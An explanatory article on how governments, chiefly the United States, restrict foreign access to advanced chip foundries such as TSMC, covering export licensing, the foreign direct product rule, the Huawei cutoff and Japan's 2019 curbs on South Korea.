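# How governments restrict foreign access to advanced chip fabrication, and how early restrictions shape later ones

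## How advanced chips are made to order and how exports are controlled

Governments restrict foreign access to advanced chip fabrication by deciding which foreign companies a chip factory may serve. They can do this because most companies that design advanced chips rely on foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs, and very few foundries can make the fastest chips. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). In 2020, a US rule cut the Chinese telecoms company Huawei off from TSMC. Another US rule, dated 19 November 2026, led TSMC and its South Korean rival Samsung to halt some orders from Chinese chip designers. Both rules are part of export control law, which is decades older than the foundry business and developed to regulate finished goods crossing a border.

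### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the Blackwell line of AI processors, introduced in 2024, but owns no chip factory. Its engineers lay out billions of transistors, the switches that do the computing, in specialised design software. According to *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), three firms hold about 70% of the market for that software: Cadence and Synopsys, both American, and Mentor Graphics, a US-based subsidiary of the German company Siemens. US companies had about 69% of the world market for chip design in 2024, Taiwanese companies 17% and Chinese companies 12%, also according to Tung. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and writes to promote the island as a partner, though most of the numbers come from market researchers and from Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI).

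The design then goes to TSMC in Taiwan, where a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, goes through the same cycle many times. One machine deposits a film on the wafer. Another projects a pattern through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, a step called photolithography. Etching removes the film wherever the coating leaves it bare, and ion implantation drives foreign atoms into the silicon to set how well each region conducts. Layers of copper wiring go on top. The foundry tests the wafer electrically before it is cut into separate chips, called dies.

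A die cannot be larger than the area a lithography machine exposes in one shot, and Nvidia's designs had grown almost to that limit. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason Nvidia built Blackwell from multiple dies connected by a fast link.

Most leading AI chips also use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers and placed beside the processor. The main suppliers are SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, which does much of its HBM work in Taiwan. TSMC joins the processor and memory using a packaging method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). CoWoS capacity has been short since 2023, so some orders have spilled over to firms that package and test chips, such as SPIL in Taiwan and the American company Amkor. US rules call such a firm an OSAT. Taiwan had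 about 48% of the world's packaging and testing business in 2025, according to an ITRI estimate that Tung reproduces. Server makers such as Foxconn then build the packaged chips into machines, typically for cloud companies.

A foundry makes almost all of its chips to order, so it knows which customer ordered each one. TSMC made 11,878 different products for 522 customers in 2024. Designers usually settle a chip's design one to three years before production, so a customer that loses access to one foundry cannot quickly take the same design files to another.

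The customers and the factories are mostly in different countries. According to estimates by the consultancy Yole Group in Silicon Semiconductor's *Semiconductor foundry landscape to transform by 2030*, US companies account for 57% of world demand for wafers, but the US has only about 10% of foundry capacity, while Taiwan has 23% of capacity and 4% of demand. ITRI puts Taiwan's share of the foundry market much higher, at 78.6% in 2025. The figures differ partly because ITRI measures sales and Yole measures wafers, and an advanced wafer sells for much more than one made with older technology. Yole also seems to count factories that companies run for their own products. Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* puts the "open" foundry market at $181 billion in 2025, and its analyst Cambou (2026), in *Three Misconceptions About the $402B Semiconductor Foundry Industry*,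 values the whole industry at more than twice that in 2026.

### Process nodes and the machines behind them

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, named with a number of nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer generation, which fits more transistors in the same area and uses less power for each operation. The number once referred to the length of the smallest feature on the chip. Wong and Plummer (2023) explain in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* that it is now a brand name for successive upgrades, and a "2 nm" chip need not have any feature that measures two nanometres. Regulators still write these labels into law because a foundry always knows which node it is running.

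The two big foundries, TSMC and Samsung, stopped making their newest transistors flat at the generation TSMC calls 16 nm and Samsung calls 14 nm. Intel had already done so at 22 nm, in its own processors. Current in a flat, or planar, transistor runs along the surface of the silicon, while in the newer design it runs through a raised fin with the controlling gate around three sides, which leaks less and switches at lower power. The market researcher TrendForce separates "mature" from "advanced" processes at this generation, and US rules draw the line in the same place.

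Lithography becomes the obstacle at around 7 nm. Foundries long drew their patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with wavelengths no shorter than 193 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nm, which can draw much finer lines in a single exposure. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells these machines. A foundry without them can expose the same layer several times through different masks, but each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, which lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. China's largest foundry, SMIC, lacks EUV machines and aimed to start mass production at 5 nm in 2025 with DUV alone. Tung expects its costs to remain higher and its yields lower as a result.

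The newest node on the market is 2 nm. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm-class devices on sale in the first quarter of 2026, some months before the first expected from TSMC. TSMC has so far kept its lead, because releasing one product first does not show that a company can make millions of good chips for other companies. AI processors use slightly older nodes and have been moving from 4 nm to 3 nm since late 2025.

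TSMC's share of foundry revenue across all nodes reached 75% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts it at 72.5% one quarter earlier, up from the firm's figure of about 60% for the start of 2023. The industry became more dependent on one company while governments were writing restrictions on it. Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) forecasts a share of 44% for 2026, but its definition of the market includes packaging and companies that make their own chips.

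A company's share of advanced chip production depends heavily on which chips count as advanced. Writers often credit TSMC with more than 90%, but Cambou objects that people define "advanced" inconsistently and that such figures tend to understate TSMC's lead in the most advanced chips.

| What the share measures | TSMC | Samsung | Intel | SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry revenue, all nodes, Q3 2026 (Counterpoint Research) | 75% | 6% | – | 5% |
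| Capacity at 16 nm and below, Q4 2025 (TrendForce forecast, in Tung) | 69% | 21% | 10% | – |
| Planned capacity at 4–6 nm, 2029 (ITRI, in Tung) | 85% | 12% | – | 3% |
| Planned capacity at 3 nm, 2029 (ITRI, in Tung) | 69% | 23% | 8% | – |
| Planned capacity at 2 nm, 2029 (ITRI, in Tung) | 53% | 19% | 12% | – |

Outside customers have less choice than the capacity figures suggest. Intel uses much of its capacity to make its own processors, and Samsung does the same with some of its capacity. TrendForce's split covers only Intel, Samsung and TSMC. The 2029 rows assume that every company builds what it has announced on time, though Intel and Samsung have already fallen behind schedule; the remaining 16% at 2 nm belongs to Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*, no other company offers volume and yield comparable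 to TSMC's for large orders at the leading edge.

### Why nobody builds a second TSMC quickly

TSMC's expansion in Arizona gives an idea of the cost, even for the world's most experienced foundry with strong political support and customers such as Apple and Nvidia already waiting. TSMC announced the first factory in 2020, began installing equipment in 2022 and reached volume production of 4 nm chips at the end of 2024. A second factory should start mass production at 3 nm in the second half of 2027. The budget began at $12 billion, rose to $40 billion with the second factory, and is now $165 billion for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre.

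Plants for older chip technology are not much faster to build. TSMC and three European partners began work in late 2024 on a €10 billion plant in Dresden for nodes no newer than 16/12 nm, and they expect production to start by late 2027.

Much of the money goes into machines, and EUV systems are among the most expensive. Even a company that can afford them needs years to raise its yield, because engineers have to run the process, find what spoils the chips and adjust hundreds of steps. Intel was selling a product made with its newest process in early 2026, but Tom's Hardware does not expect that process to reach normal industry yields until 2027. TSMC keeps nearly 7,000 research staff in Taiwan and starts each new node there. Taiwan's economics ministry expects the island to hold about 85% of the company's advanced capacity in 2030, even with production in Arizona.

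### Licences, lists and country groups

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. Most exports do not need one. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides which do. Its rules also cover goods that move from one foreign country to another. Under the foreign direct product rule, they extend to some goods made entirely abroad with US technology, so a sale from Taiwan to China can need a US licence.

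BIS reviews license applications under a policy it announces in advance. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. Approval is still possible, but a foundry can hardly reserve capacity years ahead for a customer when approval is so uncertain. BIS also sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the chip rules usually add Macau. Many of these rules apply based on where a company's ultimate parent, the firm at the top of its ownership chain, is headquartered, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

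A control can apply to a product, a named buyer or a use. BIS introduced a product control on 7 October 2022, when it began to require a licence for any chip bound for China that exceeded a performance threshold, whoever the buyer was. The weak point of this control was the threshold, because some chips below it could train AI models nearly as well as those above it. After learning this, BIS tightened the threshold in October 2023 and extended the licence requirement to more countries, including the rest of Group D:5. BIS describes these changes in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the 2025 foundry rule for short. The threshold also determines how much performance a buyer loses. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that proposed changes in US policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips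 from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

The Entity List controls exports by buyer, naming foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. A listing can block goods that an unlisted company in the same country may buy freely. In October 2023, BIS added 13 Chinese organisations that were developing advanced chips. It added 16 more organisations in January 2025, 14 under China and two under Singapore. Because the list works by name, buyers can try to evade it by using other names, and BIS reports persistent attempts to get round it through intermediaries and shell companies.

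A use control requires a licence for an item that would otherwise not need one, because of what the recipient will do with it, such as building a supercomputer in China. Whether the requirement applies depends on what the seller knows about that use. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, called "red flags", and a seller that notices one must ask questions before it ships.

Product controls are especially hard for a foundry to apply. It knows which node it is using, but the legal threshold concerns performance, and its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file. The customer may also send the dies to another company, which can package them into a faster product that the foundry never sees. Since January 2025, US rules have therefore required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is controlled, unless the presumption is overcome in a way the rules allow.

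### The security case and China's objection

The US justifies its controls on the grounds that large AI models need a great deal of computing power, which only advanced chips supply in quantity. BIS argues that such models could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, guide autonomous weapons and make military planning faster and more accurate. It also cites surveillance and repression abroad, and relies on a 2018 law that directs it to control goods for military programmes that threaten the United States or its allies. The controls matter more because chips improve quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI, has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a buyer stuck with one generation for three years ends up with chips about a quarter as fast as the newest.

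China's government rejects the security argument. It responded to the October 2022 controls by accusing the United States of abusing export control to protect its technological lead, and it filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization that December. Beijing says the controls aim to contain China's development and that military risk is a pretext. The text of the 2025 foundry rule gives this objection some support, because BIS lists China's much reduced ability to produce its own advanced chips among the results of the 2022 controls. The same chip can train a model for military planners, a hospital or a bank, so a foundry cannot refuse military orders for it without also refusing civilian ones. The two governments disagree far more about the purpose of the controls than about these effects.

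## The conditions under which a cutoff works

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), published a year before Huawei lost access to TSMC, offers a theory of how such a cutoff could happen. It argues that global commerce has concentrated in a few organisations that almost everyone has to use, and that a government with authority over one of them can coerce firms and countries far beyond its borders. Its main cases are bank payments and the internet, so the theory needs some adjustment to apply to chip factories.

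### Watching a network and denying access to it

Farrell and Newman analyze economic pressure by looking at the shape of the whole economic network, whereas earlier theories focused on the size of a country's market or on how much one country depended on another for a particular good. Money, data and goods tend to flow through hubs, which have far more connections than other members of the network. Hubs grow for commercial reasons. Costs fall with scale, many services become more useful as more people join, and the busiest supplier learns fastest. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks, grew from serving about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

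A government can use a hub to watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to deny a rival the use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either way, the government needs jurisdiction over the hub and institutions that can give orders to its operators. The United States collected vast amounts of data from American internet companies but had no legal mechanism for making them cut off another country. The European Union had SWIFT on its own territory but no counterpart to the US Treasury's sanctions office, so it could act through SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously. The oil market has too many sellers for any government to control it from a single point.

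A large foundry resembles a hub like SWIFT in its economies of scale and in how much it learns from each order. But a chip designer that leaves TSMC needs only one other factory able to make its chips, whereas a bank that leaves SWIFT needs thousands of other banks to follow. A single government with enough money and time could build that factory, so time matters more for foundries than for payments.

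Liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expect dependence to run in both directions, and lopsided networks to even out as new links form. Farrell and Newman think the imbalance lasts, at least in the short to medium term, but they accept that exploiting it drives rivals to look for ways to escape their dependence. They give the example of China, which seems to have begun fundamentally rethinking its reliance on foreign chipmakers when the United States moved to shut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE out of global supply chains in 2018.

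Companies may also resist. Gjesvik (2022), in *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence*, objects that the theory assumes they will obey, and compares two building booms in transatlantic internet cables. In the earlier boom, a consortium of 48 telecoms operators, many of them wholly or partly state-owned, built the TAT-14 cable. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon now drive the investment in new cables. The network is about as centralised as before, but governments have less power over its owners. The objection is weaker for foundries, which cannot easily move and depend on foreign machines and software, but it explains why a government needs more than a law to make companies comply.

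*Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Beaumier and Cartwright, 2024) explains how the United States could deny assembled chips to others when it accounted for only 13% of world trade in them in 2019. The paper divides the industry into networks for design, materials, production equipment and assembled chips, and finds the US position marginal in all except design. Control over design gave Washington its power over finished chips made elsewhere. The paper probably underrates the US hold on equipment, since three American companies supply about 40% of the world's chipmaking machines, according to *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024).

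### Five conditions

Together, the theory and the replies to it suggest that a foundry cutoff works only if there are few suppliers, the restricting side has legal power over them, the target has no adequate substitute within the period that matters, the customer can be identified, and the restricting side is willing to bear the harm to itself.

A cutoff is more likely to work when suppliers are few, because the government has few companies to direct and the customer has few alternatives. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) gives the example of nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives in the First World War. Chile produced almost 80% of the world's supply, and a British blockade stopped Germany from buying it. Market share is only a rough guide to a customer's alternatives, though, because a foundry with 5% of the market and idle machines can take on a chip designer's orders when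 one with 20% and a full order book cannot.

Britain had no authority over Chile's mines and relied on its navy. To direct a foreign foundry, a government needs a rule that the foundry will obey. Such a rule usually rests on control over something the foundry cannot do without, such as design software or machines. The rule has to cover every adequate supplier, wherever its factories are, because a single supplier that is not covered and has spare capacity can undo the cutoff.

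The effect of a cutoff depends on how long the buyer needs to find a substitute. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), chokepoint power depends on market share, switching costs, inventories, and the time needed to approve a new supplier or build new capacity. Even when a rival chip exists, its buyers may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers. How long the supply gap must last depends on the aim of the cutoff. A one-year cutoff could ruin a phone maker, which may lose its customers for good if it misses one product cycle. A government that wants to hold back another country's AI industry needs the gap to last through several generations of chips.

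A foundry cannot refuse a restricted company if it does not know that company is its real customer. TSMC made chips that ended up with Huawei after the 2020 cutoff. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* treats this as evidence that restricted companies can still get chips through foundries. Denying access therefore depends on monitoring who has it, although Farrell and Newman present denial and monitoring as separate powers. Packaging makes monitoring harder. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US chip industry's lobby group, pointed out to BIS that a packaging firm that vouches for a chip before the foundry ships the wafer can only describe the planned package, because the finished one does not exist yet.

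A cutoff also costs the restricting side money. Its foundries lose orders, and its other suppliers may lose customers who fear being cut off next. The Semiconductor Industry Association says about 70% of the US industry's revenue comes from overseas, and warns that foreign buyers will have US technology "designed out" of their products. The association has an obvious interest in looser rules, but the mechanism it describes is plausible. The target government may also retaliate. These losses and any retaliation have little bearing on how much a cutoff hurts the target, but they determine how long a government maintains it.

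### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A chip designer orders 10,000 wafers a month from a foreign foundry at a yield of 80%, which gives it as many working chips as 8,000 perfect wafers would. The foreign foundry then stops serving it. The designer's domestic foundry offers 3,000 wafers a month at a yield of 50%, the equivalent of 1,500 perfect wafers. The designer keeps this share of its supply:

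(3,000 × 0.50) ÷ (10,000 × 0.80) = 1,500 ÷ 8,000 = 18.75%, or about 19%

The cutoff removes the other 81%. That figure assumes that every wafer holds the same number of chips and that the domestic chips are as good as the foreign ones. If the domestic foundry uses an older node and each chip does half as much work, the designer keeps about 9% of its computing power.

The share rises as the domestic foundry adds capacity and improves its yield:

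| Domestic capacity (wafers a month) | 50% yield | 65% yield | 80% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 19% | 24% | 30% |
| 6,000 | 38% | 49% | 60% |
| 9,000 | 56% | 73% | 90% |
| 12,000 | 75% | 98% | 100% |

If better engineering raises the domestic foundry's yield to the foreign level but the foundry adds no machines, the designer still gets only 30% of its former supply. Spending on more capacity could replace the whole supply without better engineering, because 16,000 wafers a month would be enough even at the poor yield of 50%. Half the chips would be scrap, but a government that cares more about supply than profit might pay for the waste.

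Suppose the domestic foundry adds 3,000 wafers of monthly capacity and ten percentage points of yield each year. The designer gets 19% of its former supply in the first year, 45% in the second, 79% in the third and all of it from the fourth. It loses about 19 months' worth of chips in total, slightly more than half of them in the first year. If a warning had allowed it to stockpile six months' supply, it could fill the first year's gap for a little over seven months. If the same rule cut off three designers of this size and they shared the domestic capacity equally, each would get about 6% of its former supply in the first year.

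At $15,000 a wafer, the foreign foundry loses $150 million a month. If other customers are waiting with designs ready for the same process, it might refill the capacity within a month and lose nothing more. If they take none of it in the first quarter, then 25% more of the total capacity in each later quarter, the foundry loses $1.125 billion in the first year. If nobody takes any, it loses $1.8 billion. Much of this comes out of profit, because the machines cost nearly as much idle as running. The same cutoff therefore costs the foundry much less in a boom than in a slump, though its effect on the designer is the same.

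The foundry does not regain its old position by filling the freed capacity with other orders, because the designer's orders now fund a competitor's learning. By the fourth year, that competitor has 12,000 wafers a month to sell, which is more than the designer needs.

### Japan's restrictions on South Korea, 2019–2023

On 4 July 2019, Japan tightened its controls on three materials that South Korean companies used to make chips and displays: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide. Exports were still allowed, but exporters had to apply for individual licences because bulk licences no longer covered the three materials or related technology, as Baker McKenzie's *Additional restrictions added to METI's licensing policies and procedures* explains. Japan's trade ministry, METI, said it had found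 problems in how South Korea handled sensitive goods. News media mostly saw the controls as retaliation for 2018 South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate victims of wartime forced labour.

South Korea looked very exposed based on Japan's share of world production, but less so based on Japan's share of South Korean imports. Japan made about 90% of the world's fluorinated polyimide and photoresist and about 70% of its hydrogen fluoride, according to Lee (2023), in *Seoul withdraws WTO suit about Japan's export curb*. In the customs data that Makioka and Zhang use, Japan supplied 88% of South Korea's photoresist imports in 2018, but only 32% of its hydrogen fluoride and 21% of its fluorinated polyimide. These import figures combine all grades, however, and chipmakers need the purest ones. The photoresists restricted by the new rule, mainly those used in EUV lithography,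 made up less than 1% of their customs category by weight.

Makioka and Zhang compared the restricted trade with Japan's exports of similar products and its exports to other countries. They estimate that the rule cut Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019, and the trade was still depressed in 2021. South Korea's total imports of the chemical hardly changed, because it bought more from the United States and Taiwan. By January 2020, the South Korean chemical company Soulbrain had a way to mass-produce hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chipmaking, and in September Samsung said it had begun using domestic supplies in part of its production. The South Korean government had promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years for domestic production of 100 strategic items.

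Japan's photoresist exports to South Korea barely changed, partly because the rule covered only a small part of the category and partly because METI allowed bulk licences for some shipments again from December 2019. South Korea's imports from Belgium rose by an estimated 947.5% in value, from a very small base. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which is consistent with a switch to the expensive EUV grade. According to news reports, Samsung was buying from a Belgian joint venture between IMEC, a research centre, and JSR, a Japanese company. Japan's controls applied to exports from Japan, so they did not stop a partly Japanese business from supplying the same customer from Europe.

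Evidence of damage to South Korea's chip industry is limited. Its chip exports fell in late 2019, but demand for memory chips was weak everywhere. Makioka and Zhang also find that its imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Germany collapsed in the third quarter, and suggest that companies put off buying machines for which they lacked chemicals. Such machines are few and very expensive, so the timing of deliveries could explain some of that drop.

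Sales at four of the main Japanese suppliers fell by 2.6% in 2019, 2.3% in 2020 and 10.3% in 2021, while their subsidiaries in South Korea expanded. These trends cover only four companies and do not show how much the restriction contributed. The Japanese government kept the restriction in place for 44 months, so it could evidently tolerate the cost to suppliers.

Japan eased its restrictions as relations with South Korea improved. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) describes its review of Seoul's export controls, which it finished in March 2023 as South Korea's president visited Tokyo. South Korea agreed to withdraw the complaint it had filed with the World Trade Organization in September 2019. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (2023) presents the deal as the end of the restrictions,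 but Japan's trade minister said on 17 March that the measures "have not been lifted", according to a METI transcript. Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Chip-Linked Export Controls against S. Korea* (2023) reports that METI made the three materials eligible for bulk licences again six days later. Reuters' Takenaka (2023) linked the change to North Korean missile launches and China's growing assertiveness, which gave both countries a reason to repair relations.

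South Korea could by then make high-purity hydrogen fluoride itself, so the easing made little immediate difference for that chemical, according to Asia Business Daily's *Possibility of Japan's Export Regulation Withdrawal*. The country still depended on Japan for about 70% of its photoresist, according to the same outlet's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*. Some people in the industry told TheElec they feared that easier imports would weaken the drive to develop materials domestically.

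Makioka and Zhang conclude that export controls by a single country have limited effect. This fits the Japanese case, where Japan could identify the buyers and tolerate the cost but could not stop South Korea from making substitutes or getting supplies from other countries. Their conclusion applies less well to foundries. Japan required licences but did not refuse all sales, so its restriction was much milder than a cutoff. South Korea also had world-class chipmakers ready to test new suppliers' chemicals, and a chemical plant takes far less time to build and perfect than an advanced foundry.

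### Leading-edge foundries in late 2026

Suppliers remain few, since only TSMC, Samsung and Intel have large-scale advanced capacity outside China. US leverage over TSMC and Samsung also works in practice, as both have halted some Chinese orders under the November 2026 rule. TSMC's halt applies to affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Whether US leverage lasts depends partly on the consent of Taiwan and South Korea.

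Chinese designers still lack an adequate domestic substitute for foreign foundries when they need large volumes of the fastest chips. According to The Straits Times, some were using TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November, even though SMIC can make chips at a similar node. They probably would not have accepted the legal risk if domestic foundries had matched TSMC's quality, price and volume. Chinese capacity is growing, however, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the concentration of chip manufacturing as a narrowing window for governments that want to control AI hardware. The condition already fails for less demanding chips, for which adequate domestic substitutes exist. TSMC also still offers Chinese designers its 28 nm and 40 nm processes, provided they use no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

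Of the conditions for a cutoff to work, identifying the customer has been the least reliably met. The November 2026 rule makes this easier because a foundry can no longer clear affected Chinese customers' advanced chips by checking the chips' performance itself, so a customer's ownership matters more than its chip design. TSMC's new guidance calls for closer checks on parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes. These checks also apply to orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia, but a well-disguised shell company could still pass them.

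Foundries seem able to bear the loss of Chinese orders while demand for AI chips exceeds supply. Foundry capacity is so scarce that a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires exporters seeking licences to sell certain AI chips to China to certify that the sales will not delay US customers' orders. TSMC can probably fill the freed capacity at its newest nodes quickly. Samsung may find it harder because its market share is much smaller. According to Park (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, the Financial Times named Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance as Samsung customers. Nobody has confirmed how many chips the suspension of shipments to China covers.

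The rule's costs will grow if it delays ordinary products. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, points out that chips for phones, televisions and cars also use the 16 nm and 14 nm nodes, which are about a decade old. Park cites an industry source who expects Washington to approve chips for consumer phones but thinks that waiting for the licences could disrupt production considerably.

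## The rule that lets one country license another country's foundries

US authority over TSMC's factories comes from the foreign direct product rule, part of BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the Federal Register text of the May 2020 rule on Huawei, a foreign-made product can be "subject to the EAR" if it contains more than a certain percentage of controlled US content, a test called the de minimis rule, or if it meets the foreign direct product rule's conditions on how it was made.

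### Why the content test misses chips made in Taiwan

The de minimis calculation divides the value of the controlled US parts, materials and software in a product by the value of the whole product. The threshold is 25% for most goods going to China and 10% for goods going to a few heavily sanctioned countries. This works reasonably well for products assembled from parts. At the 25% threshold, a hypothetical $10,000 server built in Taiwan would come under US rules if it contained $3,000 of controlled American chips (30%), but not if it contained $2,000 (20%).

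The American contribution to a TSMC chip is mostly machines and software, which stay in the factory or the designer's office. If a finished wafer sells for $15,000 and contains $300 of controlled US material, its US content is 2%, even if the foundry processed it on a billion dollars' worth of American machines. Huawei could therefore keep buying from TSMC after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. The listing required a licence for nearly everything subject to the EAR, but TSMC's chips generally were not.

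A supplier close to the threshold can also get under it by swapping an American part for a foreign one. A test based on machines is harder to escape, because replacing every American machine on a production line is far more difficult than swapping a part.

### How US technology brings a foreign chip under US law

The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, but for most of its history it had little effect on ordinary chips. Its older version, which is still in force, applies only to certain destinations, and only if both the US technology and the finished product are under national security controls. Most phone chips were not sensitive enough to fall under those controls. The technology must also be of a kind that requires the foreign recipient to give a written assurance about where the technology and its products will go.

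*§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, BIS's text of the rule, defines a direct product as the immediate product of using a technology or software. "Technology" means technical knowledge, such as how to run a manufacturing process, and software includes chip design programs. BIS gives each kind of technology and software a code, and the Huawei version of the rule lists 16 codes in electronics, computing and telecoms, including some for fairly ordinary technology.

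BIS treats a chip as a direct product if a US company designs it with listed US technology and has it made abroad. How the rule applies to design software is less clear. When asked about a phone whose makers used US software only at the engineering stage, BIS said the direct product would usually be the design, though the phone might still come under US rules in some other way.

A chip also qualifies if one "major component" of the plant that makes it is a direct product of listed US technology or software. This route matters more for foundries. A major component is any equipment essential to production, and production includes engineering, assembly, inspection and testing as well as manufacturing. When a company asked in 2020 what "essential" meant, BIS replied that listed equipment involved in any of these stages would count. A single American testing machine on an otherwise Japanese and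 European production line could therefore bring every chip on that line under US law.

The machine can also be built outside the United States, for example in Malaysia from an American company's technical plans. In February 2022, BIS widened this part of the Huawei version by dropping "U.S.-origin" from its description of the technology behind the machines, and did not explain why, according to the National Law Review. Since then, a machine based on foreign technology can also qualify, as long as US rules already cover that technology.

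An advanced foundry almost always meets these conditions. BIS reviewed supply-chain data before it issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), and concluded that sellers could presume that at least one qualifying US tool had been used to make any given chip. In practice, the rule's reach therefore depends on which products and buyers BIS names. If a chip meets all the conditions of one version of the rule, it is subject to the EAR, and the seller then has to check whether the sale needs a licence.

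### What the foundry must know about the buyer

The Huawei version applies only if the seller has "knowledge" that Huawei is involved. Under the EAR, knowledge includes having reason to know, so a foundry that avoids asking questions may still be liable.

BIS explains the consequences in a set of questions and answers, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022). A foundry that knows some of a customer's chips will end up in Huawei products needs a licence for that portion. If it does not know how large the portion is, it should ask the customer. If the customer does not answer, the foundry needs a licence for everything it ships to that customer. For example, if a chip designer orders 1,000 wafers and will not say whether 50 or 500 are for Huawei, the foundry needs a licence for all 1,000.

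A foundry may need a licence if Huawei is the purchaser, even when other companies do all the production work and nothing is sent to Huawei. The rule also covers unfinished wafers, so the foundry cannot avoid it by sending them to a packaging firm. But one licence can cover the whole supply chain. If a distributor has a licence to supply Huawei, the foundry can rely on it after getting written confirmation of the licence and its conditions.

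A foundry that ships chips without a required licence breaks US law, and the EAR also forbid anyone who knows of the violation from buying, financing, storing, transporting, using or servicing them. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main legal basis for BIS's controls, civil fines can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Wilful violators can face up to 20 years in prison. In April 2023, the American disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion worth of drives without the licences that the 2020 rule required.

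BIS can also bar a company from receiving US goods. This is probably worse for a foundry than a fine, because its American machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturers' engineers.

### The texts of May and August 2020

BIS wrote the first Huawei version of the rule, which took effect on 15 May 2020, to deal with HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design unit. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Imposes Additional Trade Restrictions on Huawei*, BIS argued that Huawei was undermining the Entity List restrictions by having outside manufacturers make HiSilicon's chips with American technology and software. The rule required a licence if a foundry used qualifying equipment to make a chip that was the product of a listed Huawei company's software or technology, and knew that the chip was destined for a listed Huawei company. It also covered Huawei's own chip designs if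 its engineers had produced them with listed software.

Under the May text, Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. The text was also hard to apply, because many chips combine the work of several designers and suppliers could not always tell whether Huawei had contributed enough to bring a chip under the rule. BIS also pointed to attempts to produce Chinese chips outside US controls by using a foundry's own design rules, which specify how to lay out a chip that the foundry can make. It said the gaps were unfair to sellers whose comparable chips needed a licence.

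BIS removed the condition about Huawei's designs on 17 August. Under *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), the rule applies to a chip made on qualifying equipment "no matter from whose design". The seller needs a licence if it knows that Huawei is a party to the transaction in any role, or that the chip will go into something that Huawei makes, buys or orders. The rule therefore covers a chip inside a camera module that another company sells to Huawei. BIS also added 38 Huawei affiliates to the 115 Huawei companies already listed. Best, Dayanim and colleagues (2020), in *Commerce Simplifies—but Expands—the Foreign Direct Product Rule for Huawei*, describe the new text as simpler and broader.

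In 2020, TSMC made the Kirin 9000, a 5 nm processor that HiSilicon designed for Huawei's most expensive phones. Under the May text, TSMC needed a licence to supply it because the production line used qualifying equipment and Huawei had both designed and ordered the chip. Designing it with non-American software would not have removed the requirement, because the May text covered chips made on such equipment "whether or not" the design itself was subject to the EAR. The August text also required a licence, regardless of who had designed the chip.

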